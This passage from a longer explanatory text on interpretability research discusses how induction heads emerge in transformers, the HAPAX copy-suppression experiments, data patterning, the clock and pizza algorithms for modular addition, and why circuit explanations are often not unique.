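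As a check that HAPAX suppresses copying, the models received 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's.

HAPAX also gives the model fewer tokens to learn from, which alone might have weakened copying. As a control, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model, masking the same number of positions in each text but choosing them at random. After 5,000 steps, the results were as follows.

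| Model | Accuracy on random repetition | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The number of masked tokens made almost no difference, so the loss of copying must come from which tokens HAPAX masks. The control ran for only 5,000 of the 19,900 steps. That covers the period in which copying emerges, but it leaves open whether random masking would have affected few-shot learning later.

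The models' attention heads also differed clearly. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. In the HAPAX model only one head did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. This is what one would expect if the HAPAX model had learned to avoid repetition.

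### Few-shot results with and without the answer in the prompt

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks they call abstractive, which require an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as a country's capital or the plural of a word. Each prompt contained five examples. On extractive tasks, where the model only has to pick the answer out of the prompt, the HAPAX model did worse in all but one of the cases where the difference was significant.

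Some of the abstractive tasks have few possible answers. One that asks which instrument a musician plays, for example, has only four. The right answer often appears among the prompt's examples by chance, so a model could score well by repeating an answer from the prompt. Şahin and colleagues therefore tested each task twice, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts whose examples never included the correct answer.

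| Type of task (number) | Ordinary model, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
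| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

With ordinary prompts, the two models did about equally well on average. The difference was significant on 22 tasks, and the HAPAX model was better on 13 of them. With the correct answer excluded, it was better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference.

The HAPAX model's advantage with excluded answers is less impressive than it looks. In this setting, copying an answer from the examples is always wrong. The ordinary model tends to do this, whereas the HAPAX model has learned to avoid answers it has already seen after the same token. On a task with two labels, a model could get every question right by choosing the label that the examples don't use. Something like this probably happened in a larger pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters. When judging the sentiment of a passage, the HAPAX model got 28.8% right with ordinary prompts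 and 86.7% when the examples never showed the correct label.

This problem most affects the three tasks with whole sentences, which ask for the topic of a news item, the answer to a common-sense question, or the sentiment of a passage. With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model falls from 39.2% to 9.4%, perhaps because it avoids labels it has just seen. Few-shot classification normally involves reusing labels from the examples, so this is a real loss of few-shot ability. But neither version of the test can distinguish understanding the task from a tendency to repeat or avoid labels.

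The tasks on word forms and meanings are more informative, because their answers hardly ever appear among the examples and both versions of the test give nearly the same scores. The HAPAX model formed 76.6% of plurals and 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 63.9% and 55.3% for the ordinary model. Avoiding repetition may help a little here too, but it can't by itself produce the past tense of a verb. Both models also did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples. The translation results add little, since both models got almost everything wrong.

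### What happens to the inference from timing

Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models from different random seeds, with one model in each pair trained with HAPAX and one without. In the ordinary models, $S$ peaked at step 1,600. Few-shot accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000, then rose at about the same time in both kinds of model. On this measure, few-shot learning doesn't begin in the same window as the induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt had reported that few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the time induction heads appear, but they had only eight snapshots of each model, and their prompts could contain the correct answer.

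The results for $S$ also point to copying. In the ordinary model $S$ rose abruptly, while in the HAPAX model it got worse during training. That alone is weak evidence, since HAPAX trains the model to do badly on repeated text. Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated $S$ using only tokens that copying could not have predicted. The ordinary model's abrupt rise disappeared, and its score no longer differed significantly from the HAPAX model's. So the jump Olsson and colleagues found seems to be mostly a jump in copying. Their claim holds up fairly well for the measure they used, at least near the transition, but it doesn't extend to few-shot learning.

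The HAPAX model never went through the abrupt transition and still learned many few-shot tasks, so it is a counterexample to the claim that the transition is a prerequisite for few-shot learning. The main comparison uses a single seed, but the additional runs and the larger models show the same pattern. In the additional runs, the ordinary models had 8 and 9 heads that exceeded 80% on prefix matching, while the HAPAX models had 1 and 2. These runs used different hardware and numerical precision from the main one, so they are a better check on the overall pattern than on the exact figures.

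The experiment doesn't show that few-shot learning can develop without an induction circuit. HAPAX weakens prefix matching but doesn't remove it, probably in part because models learn previous-token heads for other reasons. If the ordinary model's accuracy on random repetition stayed near 94%, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 13.3% at step 5,000 to around 30% at the end, so it had some ability to copy and was improving. A weak induction circuit might have been enough for few-shot learning to start.

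HAPAX also doesn't rule out the shared-cause explanation, because it does not stop a model from learning to compose its layers. Function-vector heads still formed, and removing them harmed few-shot accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, as in Yin and Steinhardt's models. Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually. Few-shot learning could therefore depend on previous-token heads even where it doesn't depend on the induction heads that read from them.

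A stricter version of HAPAX suppressed copying further, but its results are harder to interpret. It treats tokens with similar embeddings as equal, such as "National" with and without a space in front, and masks 52.5% of the text. Accuracy on random repetition ended 89% below the ordinary model's. On the abstractive tasks, this version averaged 10.9% with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the answer excluded, both lower than the ordinary model. Few-shot learning may get worse when so little induction is left, but masking half of the text also removes much that is unrelated to copying, and there was no random-masking control at this rate.

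A more direct test would prevent induction heads from forming. Şahin and colleagues tried this before settling on HAPAX. When they penalised prefix matching on random sequences, the model avoided it on those sequences but kept using it on ordinary text. When they applied the penalty to the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. They also tried resetting the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

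## Other reasons a model has to learn the same parts

HAPAX models still develop some prefix matching, even though exact copying never lowers their training loss. A model may therefore learn parts of the induction circuit for other reasons. If so, finding a previous-token head and an induction head together doesn't show that the model learned one because of the other. Whether it did depends on how much each part lowers the loss, and on whether the part does so alone or only once the other exists.

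### Two accounts of why both heads appear

Induction heads usually appear suddenly. A common explanation, which Singh and colleagues trace to Neel Nanda, is that two heads in different layers have to interact, and presumably neither lowers the loss alone. The earlier head writes the record "preceded by A", and the later head reads it to predict B, so neither helps with that prediction without the other. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change would lower the loss, so at first it hardly develops either head. Once both exist in a weak form, improving one makes the other more useful, and both develop quickly.

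Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of three interacting vectors. It works in much the same way with three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should be 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

The rates for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. If all three numbers start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of only 0.0001 at first. Fixing one or two of them at 1 from the start makes the rest much easier to learn.

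| Numbers left to learn | Time until the product reaches ½ |
|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 99 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 4.6 |
| $a$ | 0.7 |

With two or three numbers to learn, the loss stays almost flat and then drops abruptly. With one, it falls smoothly from the start.

On the rival account, a previous-token head lowers the loss before any induction head exists. It can help with detokenisation, the joining of word pieces that the tokenizer has split. GPT-2 receives "sapiens" as "sap" and "iens", and it can predict the token after "iens" better with the information that "sap" came before. The head can also help with short-range word statistics. After "of", "America" is a much better guess if the word before "of" was "States". Later heads can then use the previous-token information already stored for these purposes. Şahin and colleagues suggest this as a reason why prefix matching survived in their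 HAPAX models.

Both accounts predict that an induction head will form sooner in a model that already has a previous-token head, so this speed-up can't show which is right. Their predictions differ when induction brings no benefit. In that case, the previous-token head should not form if neither head lowers the loss alone, but it should still form, though perhaps in a weaker version, if it has other uses.

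### Joining word pieces in GPT-2

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for detokenisation in GPT-2's first attention layer without running the model on any text. This is possible because the layer's input at each position is just a token embedding $e$ plus a position embedding $p$, rescaled by a factor $\sigma$. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ therefore splits into six terms:

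$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, and $b$ comes from its query bias. The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ depends only on which two tokens the head compares. Kamoda and colleagues calculated it for the token "iens" paired with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, the two highest values were for "sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gave high values to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

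To check this beyond a few examples, they compared the values with how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text. Their measure is roughly the chance that a token that really precedes the current one gets a higher value than a random token. A head whose values were unrelated to such pairs would score 0.5. Head 7 scored 0.88, and eight of the layer's 12 heads scored above 0.5. Head 1, which favours copies of the current token instead, was among the heads with low scores.

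The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Combined with the preference for matching word pieces, this is enough for a head to find the rest of a word. On real text, head 7 attended mostly to the nearest tokens, much as the weights implied, but the position terms alone predicted head 1's attention poorly.

This is good evidence that GPT-2 benefits from combining neighbouring tokens early on. Other studies that Kamoda and colleagues cite support this, including one that recovered whole words from the activations at a single position. But the heads that supply GPT-2 small's induction heads on the two-name sentences, 2.2 and 4.11, are in later layers. They attend to the previous token almost regardless of what it is, whereas head 7 also prefers particular pairs. We also can't tell from a finished model's weights how much a head lowered the loss during training, or when. So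 training GPT-2 provides the incentive that the rival account requires, but this evidence doesn't establish that the incentive produced the induction circuit's previous-token heads.

### The order of learning on ordinary text

If previous-token heads have uses of their own, they might appear well before induction heads. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracked a two-layer language model through training and found that the heads appeared in roughly this order.

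| Training steps | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads |

The phrases require information about position, and while the model was learning them, some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token. This fits the idea that learning short-range statistics causes previous-token heads to start forming. The estimate of when induction heads form relies partly on the paper's unusual version of the prefix-matching score, but in-context learning, measured by loss, also improves in the last of these periods.

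However, the heads that later form the circuit begin to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream during steps 900–6,500, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs show any sign of induction. Training could therefore be strengthening the previous-token head because it helps a faint induction head, even though the previous-token head becomes visible first. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the same stages, but it studies the same model, so it doesn't provide independent evidence for the order.

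### A trained layer in an untrained model

Şahin and colleagues tried to test whether later heads can use previous-token information without being trained to. They took the ordinary model at step 5,000 and found the earliest layer with a strong previous-token head. Neither that layer nor any before it contained a strong prefix-matching head. They then inserted the layer's output into the same model at its random initialisation and measured prefix matching in the later, untrained heads. The highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

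The patch raised the share of attention that the best untrained head put on the right position from about 8% to about 12%. The strongest heads in the trained model exceed 80%, so the patch closed only about a sixteenth of the gap. A head with a score of 0.122 would be almost useless for copying. The rise might still matter as a starting point, because training can strengthen a weak tendency more easily than it can create one.

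The experiment lacks a control needed to support even this modest reading. The patch inserted the layer's whole output, not just the record of the previous token. Anything else in that output that makes positions easier to tell apart could have changed the random heads' attention. Removing the previous-token heads from the trained model before copying its layer would show whether the record itself is responsible. The statistical test doesn't settle this either, because it compares the best heads with the average of all the others. The highest-scoring heads in a random network would probably pass such a test without any patch.

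The layer's source is also a problem, because the ordinary model could already copy reliably by step 5,000. Its previous-token heads had therefore developed in a model that benefited from induction, so the experiment can't show that such heads arise for other reasons. A layer from the HAPAX model would have been a better choice.

Which heads scored higher after the patch is more informative than how much their scores rose. The three highest-scoring heads after the patch were all among the top five for prefix matching in the finished ordinary model. Three heads picked at random from the model's 128 would all be in a given top five about once in 34,000 draws. Two of the HAPAX model's top three heads also scored higher after the patch, and both models started from the same random weights. Şahin and colleagues conclude that some of the remaining prefix matching may reflect tendencies the heads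 had from the start. This is a better explanation of which heads come to match prefixes than of why the model needs such heads at all.

### Fixing parts of the circuit throughout training

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to learn how the parts of the circuit depend on each other. From the start of training, they fixed chosen activations at the values a perfect version of some step would produce and let the model learn the rest. Unlike patching a finished model, clamping changes what the model is rewarded for learning.

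They applied it to their two-layer transformer for labelling images, with only one head active in the second layer. The circuit involves three operations. The first layer copies each image's identity to the label after it. The second layer matches the final image with one of these copied identities, then copies that label to the output.

| Clamped | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
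| Nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First-layer attention only | the rest of the circuit | similar |
| The whole first-layer operation | matching and copying | a sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | first layer and matching | a short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | matching | nearly smooth decline |
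| First layer and matching | copying | smooth decline |

Much as in the toy model with three numbers, the loss drops abruptly when several operations have to develop together and declines more or less smoothly when only one remains. Clamping the whole first-layer operation also separated its output from the rest of the residual stream, which may account for some of that speed-up.

Clamping the copying operation shortened the drop to a quarter of its usual length. This was unexpected, because earlier work had concentrated on how an induction head finds its target, and researchers often assumed that copying the token there was easy. Singh and colleagues then varied the data. Adding classes of image made matching take longer to learn without slowing copying, and adding labels made copying take much longer without affecting matching. This is strong evidence that matching and copying are separate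 bottlenecks. A model's induction heads could therefore form late because the model is slow to learn copying, even if its previous-token heads developed early.

Singh and colleagues trained the model eight more times from the same initial weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout. Each head learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the full model, so the additional induction heads speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. How quickly a head learned on its own also didn't predict when it emerged in the full model. Head 1 was the second to emerge there, but the third slowest when trained alone. Switching off the first layer's previous-token heads throughout training would similarly test the claim that an induction head needs them to form.

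The labels in this task change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model has no word pieces to join or common phrases to learn. It still learned three previous-token heads, so the benefit of induction is enough to produce such heads, at least in a model this small. But clamping supplies a part rather than removing the reward for learning it, so we would expect the speed-ups under either account.

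### A theory in which previous-token attention comes last

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the order of learning mathematically. Its simplified transformer receives $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. Under the paper's assumptions, training can change only 19 independent numbers in the weights, however large the model is. Only three of these become large:

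- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that carries a matching record.
- $\gamma$ copies the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers let training change only these three, an induction head formed in almost the same way, and even slightly earlier. They then proved that the three always reach half strength in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, after times that grow with the number of pairs as follows:

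$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

For long inputs, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the induction head take about four times as long to form.

Copying comes first because it lowers the loss even while attention is untrained. At that stage, the attention layers return an average of everything in the input, which includes the correct label. Matching can develop next because the untrained first layer already gives a weak signal. It averages over all positions so far, so each label receives a little of the item just before it, though later labels receive less because they average over more tokens. Once the model can match and copy, a cleaner record of the previous item directly improves its answers, and attention to the previous position develops quickly.

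In this theory, the previous-token head does develop because it helps with induction. But even here, the claim that neither head lowers the loss alone is not quite right, because copying, which is one part of the induction head's job, lowers the loss by itself. Singh and colleagues' model behaved similarly on its initial plateau. It was right about 50% of the time, which means that it chose between the two labels in the input. Guessing among all five possible labels would have made it right only 20% of the time. However, first-layer heads also contributed to performance at that stage, so the second layer's copying may not explain all of the improvement over guessing.

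The order is the reverse of the one on ordinary text, where previous-token heads appear before induction heads. On the rival account, this is because word pieces and common phrases make attention to the previous token useful early in training, and the synthetic task contains neither. But the two settings differ in many other ways. The proof of the order assumes that all weights start at zero, that the vectors for items, labels and positions are perpendicular to one another, that only the three numbers can change, and that the final item always comes from the last pair. The simplified transformer also stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to a shared residual stream.

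Other theories of emergence build an order into the training procedure. In its simulations, *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) trains the feed-forward layer for 2,000 epochs, then the first attention layer for 50,000 and the second for 5,000, changing only one part at a time. Such results show that training can produce an induction mechanism in stages, but not which part would develop first if all the parts were trained together.

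### Making induction more or less useful

The most direct evidence on the disagreement comes from changing how much a model gains from induction. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, propose a general method for choosing training data that will produce a particular internal structure. They first measure susceptibilities, which describe how each part of a model would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training. If $\mu$ lists measurements of the model's parts and $h$ describes the weighting of the data, then for small changes

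$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities. Its pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in the model.

Wang and Murfet applied this to a two-layer, attention-only model with 3 million parameters and 16 heads, the same kind of model whose stages appear in the table above. One of the main patterns in its susceptibilities links repeated phrases to the induction circuit, so each token's value on this pattern indicates how strongly that token promotes the circuit. They gave the tokens that promote it most a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, and trained four models with different random seeds at each weight.

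With a weight of 0, induction heads almost never formed. With the normal weight of 1, models typically had one induction head and sometimes two. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier and reached higher prefix-matching scores, and models with a weight of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet report "a similar pattern" for the previous-token heads. This counts against the rival account, because if joining word pieces and learning common phrases were enough to produce strong previous-token heads, those heads should still have formed when the reward for induction was gone.

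However, the method also reduces the reward for joining pieces of words. Many of the tokens that promote the circuit, and that the method gives a weight of 0, are inside rare words that recur in a text, such as "phospholipase". The model splits these words into many pieces because its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens. The susceptibilities for word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets changed too. There was no random-masking control like the one for HAPAX.

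On the other hand, the first occurrence of a rare word still counts in the loss, and a small vocabulary splits words into more pieces than usual, which the model has to join. Both should have helped previous-token heads survive. A larger model might benefit more from these heads because it has MLP layers, where earlier studies found neurons that respond to whole words and compounds. The result is therefore decent evidence that induction strengthens previous-token heads in this small model, but weak evidence that large language models have no other reason to learn them.

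Wang and Murfet's second experiment shows why even a successful intervention needs checking. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data that two rules fit equally well. One rule checks the nesting, and the other only counts whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. On test sequences where the rules disagree, an average of 31% of answers followed the nesting rule. Adding training sequences meant to make the nesting rule more complex to implement lowered this to 0.4%. Adding sequences meant to make the counting rule more complex raised it to 49.7%, as they had hoped. But their measure of complexity showed that these sequences had mainly made the nesting rule simpler, which they had not predicted.

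### Removing one incentive at a time

These experiments suggest a general way to test why a model learns a part. Researchers can list everything the part could be useful for, then remove one use at a time from training, predicting beforehand whether the part will vanish, weaken or persist.

The predictions depend on what else the model contains. Suppose a previous-token head alone lowers the loss by 0.03, an induction head alone doesn't lower it, and the two together lower it by 0.15. If induction had no benefit, adding the previous-token head would lower the loss by 0.03 rather than 0.15, so it should still form, but perhaps later or more weakly. If the head alone didn't lower the loss either, it should not form.

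| What training rewards | Prediction if neither head helps alone | Prediction if the previous-token head has other uses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction only | both form | both form | both form in models trained on synthetic tasks |
| Other uses only | neither forms | only the previous-token head forms | both suffer in Wang and Murfet's small model |
| Both | they form together | the previous-token head may form first | it forms first on ordinary text |
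| Neither | neither forms | neither forms | a useful control |

Only the second row separates the accounts. HAPAX does not belong in that row because it also rewards avoiding repetition. To avoid the token that followed A last time, a model first has to find it, and a previous-token head together with prefix matching is a good way to do so. These parts could therefore have survived because of this new use, so their survival is not clear evidence for detokenisation.

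A cleaner test could use smeared keys, which give every attention head the preceding token's key directly. Induction heads then don't need a previous-token head, but detokenisation (joining word pieces) still requires one, because smearing changes only where heads attend and doesn't move the preceding token's identity into the current position. If previous-token heads became rare in such models, that would be good evidence that models normally learn them for induction. If they stayed as common and as strong, they must have another use, but the test wouldn't show whether that use is detokenisation, common phrases or something else.

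## Different mechanisms behind the same behaviour

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence under stated criteria. Without identifiability, researchers may show that an induction circuit accounts well for a model's behaviour even though another mechanism would pass the same tests. Researchers can check for such alternatives most easily on tasks like addition, which are simple enough that people can write out the competing algorithms in full.

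### Two ways to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The two models they studied most closely represent each number $a$ as a point on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k/p$$

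Here $p$ is the number at which counting starts again, and the whole number $k$ sets the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. A model usually has several circles with different values of $k$. The examples below use a single circle with $p = 12$ and $k = 1$, so consecutive numbers are 30° apart.

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, that gives 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the angle for 1. But the network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to multiply them:

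$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

For 10 + 3, these formulas give (0.87, 0.5), the point for 1. An attention layer can do these multiplications because it multiplies values by attention weights, both of which depend on the input.

The pizza algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues discovered, takes the midpoint between the two points and doubles the midpoint's angle. It does this without multiplying the inputs.

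| Sum modulo 12 | Angles of the two points | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Midpoint's angle | Doubled angle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 0.26 | 15° | 30° | 1 |
| 7 + 6 | 210° and 180° | 0.97 | 195° | 30° | 1 |
| 10 + 4 | 300° and 120° | 0 | none | none | none |

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. Doubling the angle needs only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two neurons can compute an absolute value.

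The two algorithms give each possible answer $c$ slightly different logits:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero when the two points are opposite each other, as in 10 + 4 modulo 12. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, so both algorithms get every sum right and accuracy can't distinguish them.

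### Telling a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two trained transformers that differed mainly in their attention, which was constant across all positions in one and learned as usual in the other. The clock algorithm multiplies the inputs, which constant attention can't do, so they checked whether the first model still used that algorithm. It didn't appear to, and they proposed the pizza algorithm to explain how that model adds.

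"The Clock and the Pizza" uses a measurement called gradient symmetricity, which compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's embedding and in the second's. In a pizza network the responses should be the same, since only the sum of the two embeddings matters. Another measurement, distance irrelevance, is close to 0 if the correct answer's logit depends almost entirely on the difference $a-b$, as it does in a pizza network. The researchers also removed all but three circles from the embeddings.

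| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle left, the constant-attention model's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain values of $a-b$. This is a good test because the pizza algorithm predicts which sums should fail. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this model's logits and the clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have taken 75% as reasonable support for it.

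Zhong and colleagues then trained many models with attention ranging from constant to fully learned. Models with more learned attention tended to score as clocks, and models with less as pizzas. Some models may use both algorithms, on different circles. But only about 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and it is not known how most of them add.

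The measurements don't show every step of the computation. Zhong and colleagues treat the dependence of the logits on $a-b$ as the defining feature of a pizza, because circuits in trained networks can be more complicated than the textbook version. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the angle doubles by listing the MLP layer's outputs for every input, without examining how the layer produces them. "Pizza" is therefore partly a behavioural label, like "induction head" when it refers to any head with a high score.

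### The case that the two are one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that clocks and pizzas aren't really different, because both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from several of its remainders. Among the numbers 0 to 11, for example, only 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, and the groups together single out one. The paper acknowledges that clocks and pizzas differ at a lower level.

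Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim. They start from the finding that the input to a typical neuron in the first MLP layer is close to a sum of two waves, one for each number. If both waves have the same shift $\phi$, then

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi) = (\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi - (\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

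where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the two numbers' angles on the circle. The two brackets on the right are the coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. All neurons that use this circle therefore receive only information about the midpoint, and their inputs form a flat disc. If the shifts were unrelated, the inputs would form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Neither case matches the clock, in which attention should already have produced points on a circle.

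Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the published clock and pizza models and looked at the neurons for one circle in each. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in both, and both showed the disc. They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. With constant or learned attention, the two numbers were usually close together, as the disc implies. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

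This is good evidence that the published clock model doesn't pass a clean sum of angles to its MLP layer, but weaker evidence that the two models run the same algorithm. Their gradients differ greatly, and similar activations on real inputs don't remove that difference, because a gradient measures how the output would change if an embedding changed slightly. Dimensions with less than 1% of the variation could also affect the output. Patching only the disc's two dimensions from one sum into another, and then patching everything except the disc, would show whether the clock model relies on the disc alone.

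The number of algorithms also depends on how coarsely researchers describe them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count even the network with the torus as an example of the same general solution, because flattening a torus in a certain way produces the disc. At a still coarser level, "adds modulo 59" describes every network that gets the sums right. An explanation this coarse can pass a test such as causal scrubbing without identifying the steps the network takes.

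### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses exhaustive search to look for rival explanations of a small network. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

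They tried both of the usual methods for finding an explanation. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible subnetwork alone and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate so that the labels in one layer followed from those in the layer before. For instance, suppose a neuron's activation is the number of inputs that are 1. It computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Some of these labels don't fit the later neurons, but many combinations remain.

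The second route is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. To test two candidate algorithms, they took the neurons assigned to one of an algorithm's variables and replaced their activations with those from another input. They then checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. A perfect score means that the output always changed as predicted.

The first route found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second found 159 perfect placements in the network, with at least one for each algorithm. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first route and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect placement of an algorithm.

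The total of 45,543 explanations is less alarming than it looks, partly because many of the 85 circuits may be versions of one another. A perfect circuit usually stays perfect if it gains a connection that does nothing. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different sets of neurons as separate, incompatible explanations. It is more serious that two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly in the same network, because intervention tests are supposed to distinguish between explanations that fit the same outputs.

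XOR is also an unusually weak constraint, because it has only four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to four. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This suggests that more complex data don't remove the problem, but it doesn't show how common it is in transformers trained on text.

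### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Testing whether a network implements an algorithm requires an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue that almost any algorithm can fit a network if the map may be any function.

An unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. Suppose a layer's activations contain enough information to recover the text A B C A. A sufficiently complicated map could decode the tokens and do the pointer arithmetic. Whenever researchers changed the pointer, it could then write back activations that make the model predict the corresponding token. The model would pass a test for pointer arithmetic even if it relied on a previous-token head.

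The natural reply is to restrict the maps. Distributed alignment search, for example, looks only for directions in the activations, so the map can't perform a long calculation itself. The restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. The test will miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated form, but if the assumption is too loose, a false algorithm may pass.

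Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues used quite simple maps, which assigned ranges of activation in small groups of neurons to 0 or 1, and still found perfect matches for two algorithms. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions in GPT-2, which shows that even the freedom to choose a single direction can be too much.

### Many circuits in language models

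Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a search several times and compare the results. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a task close to induction, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C again, and has to predict D. They divided tokens into four groups by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition with a natural mix. In each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they ran an automatic circuit search three times per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

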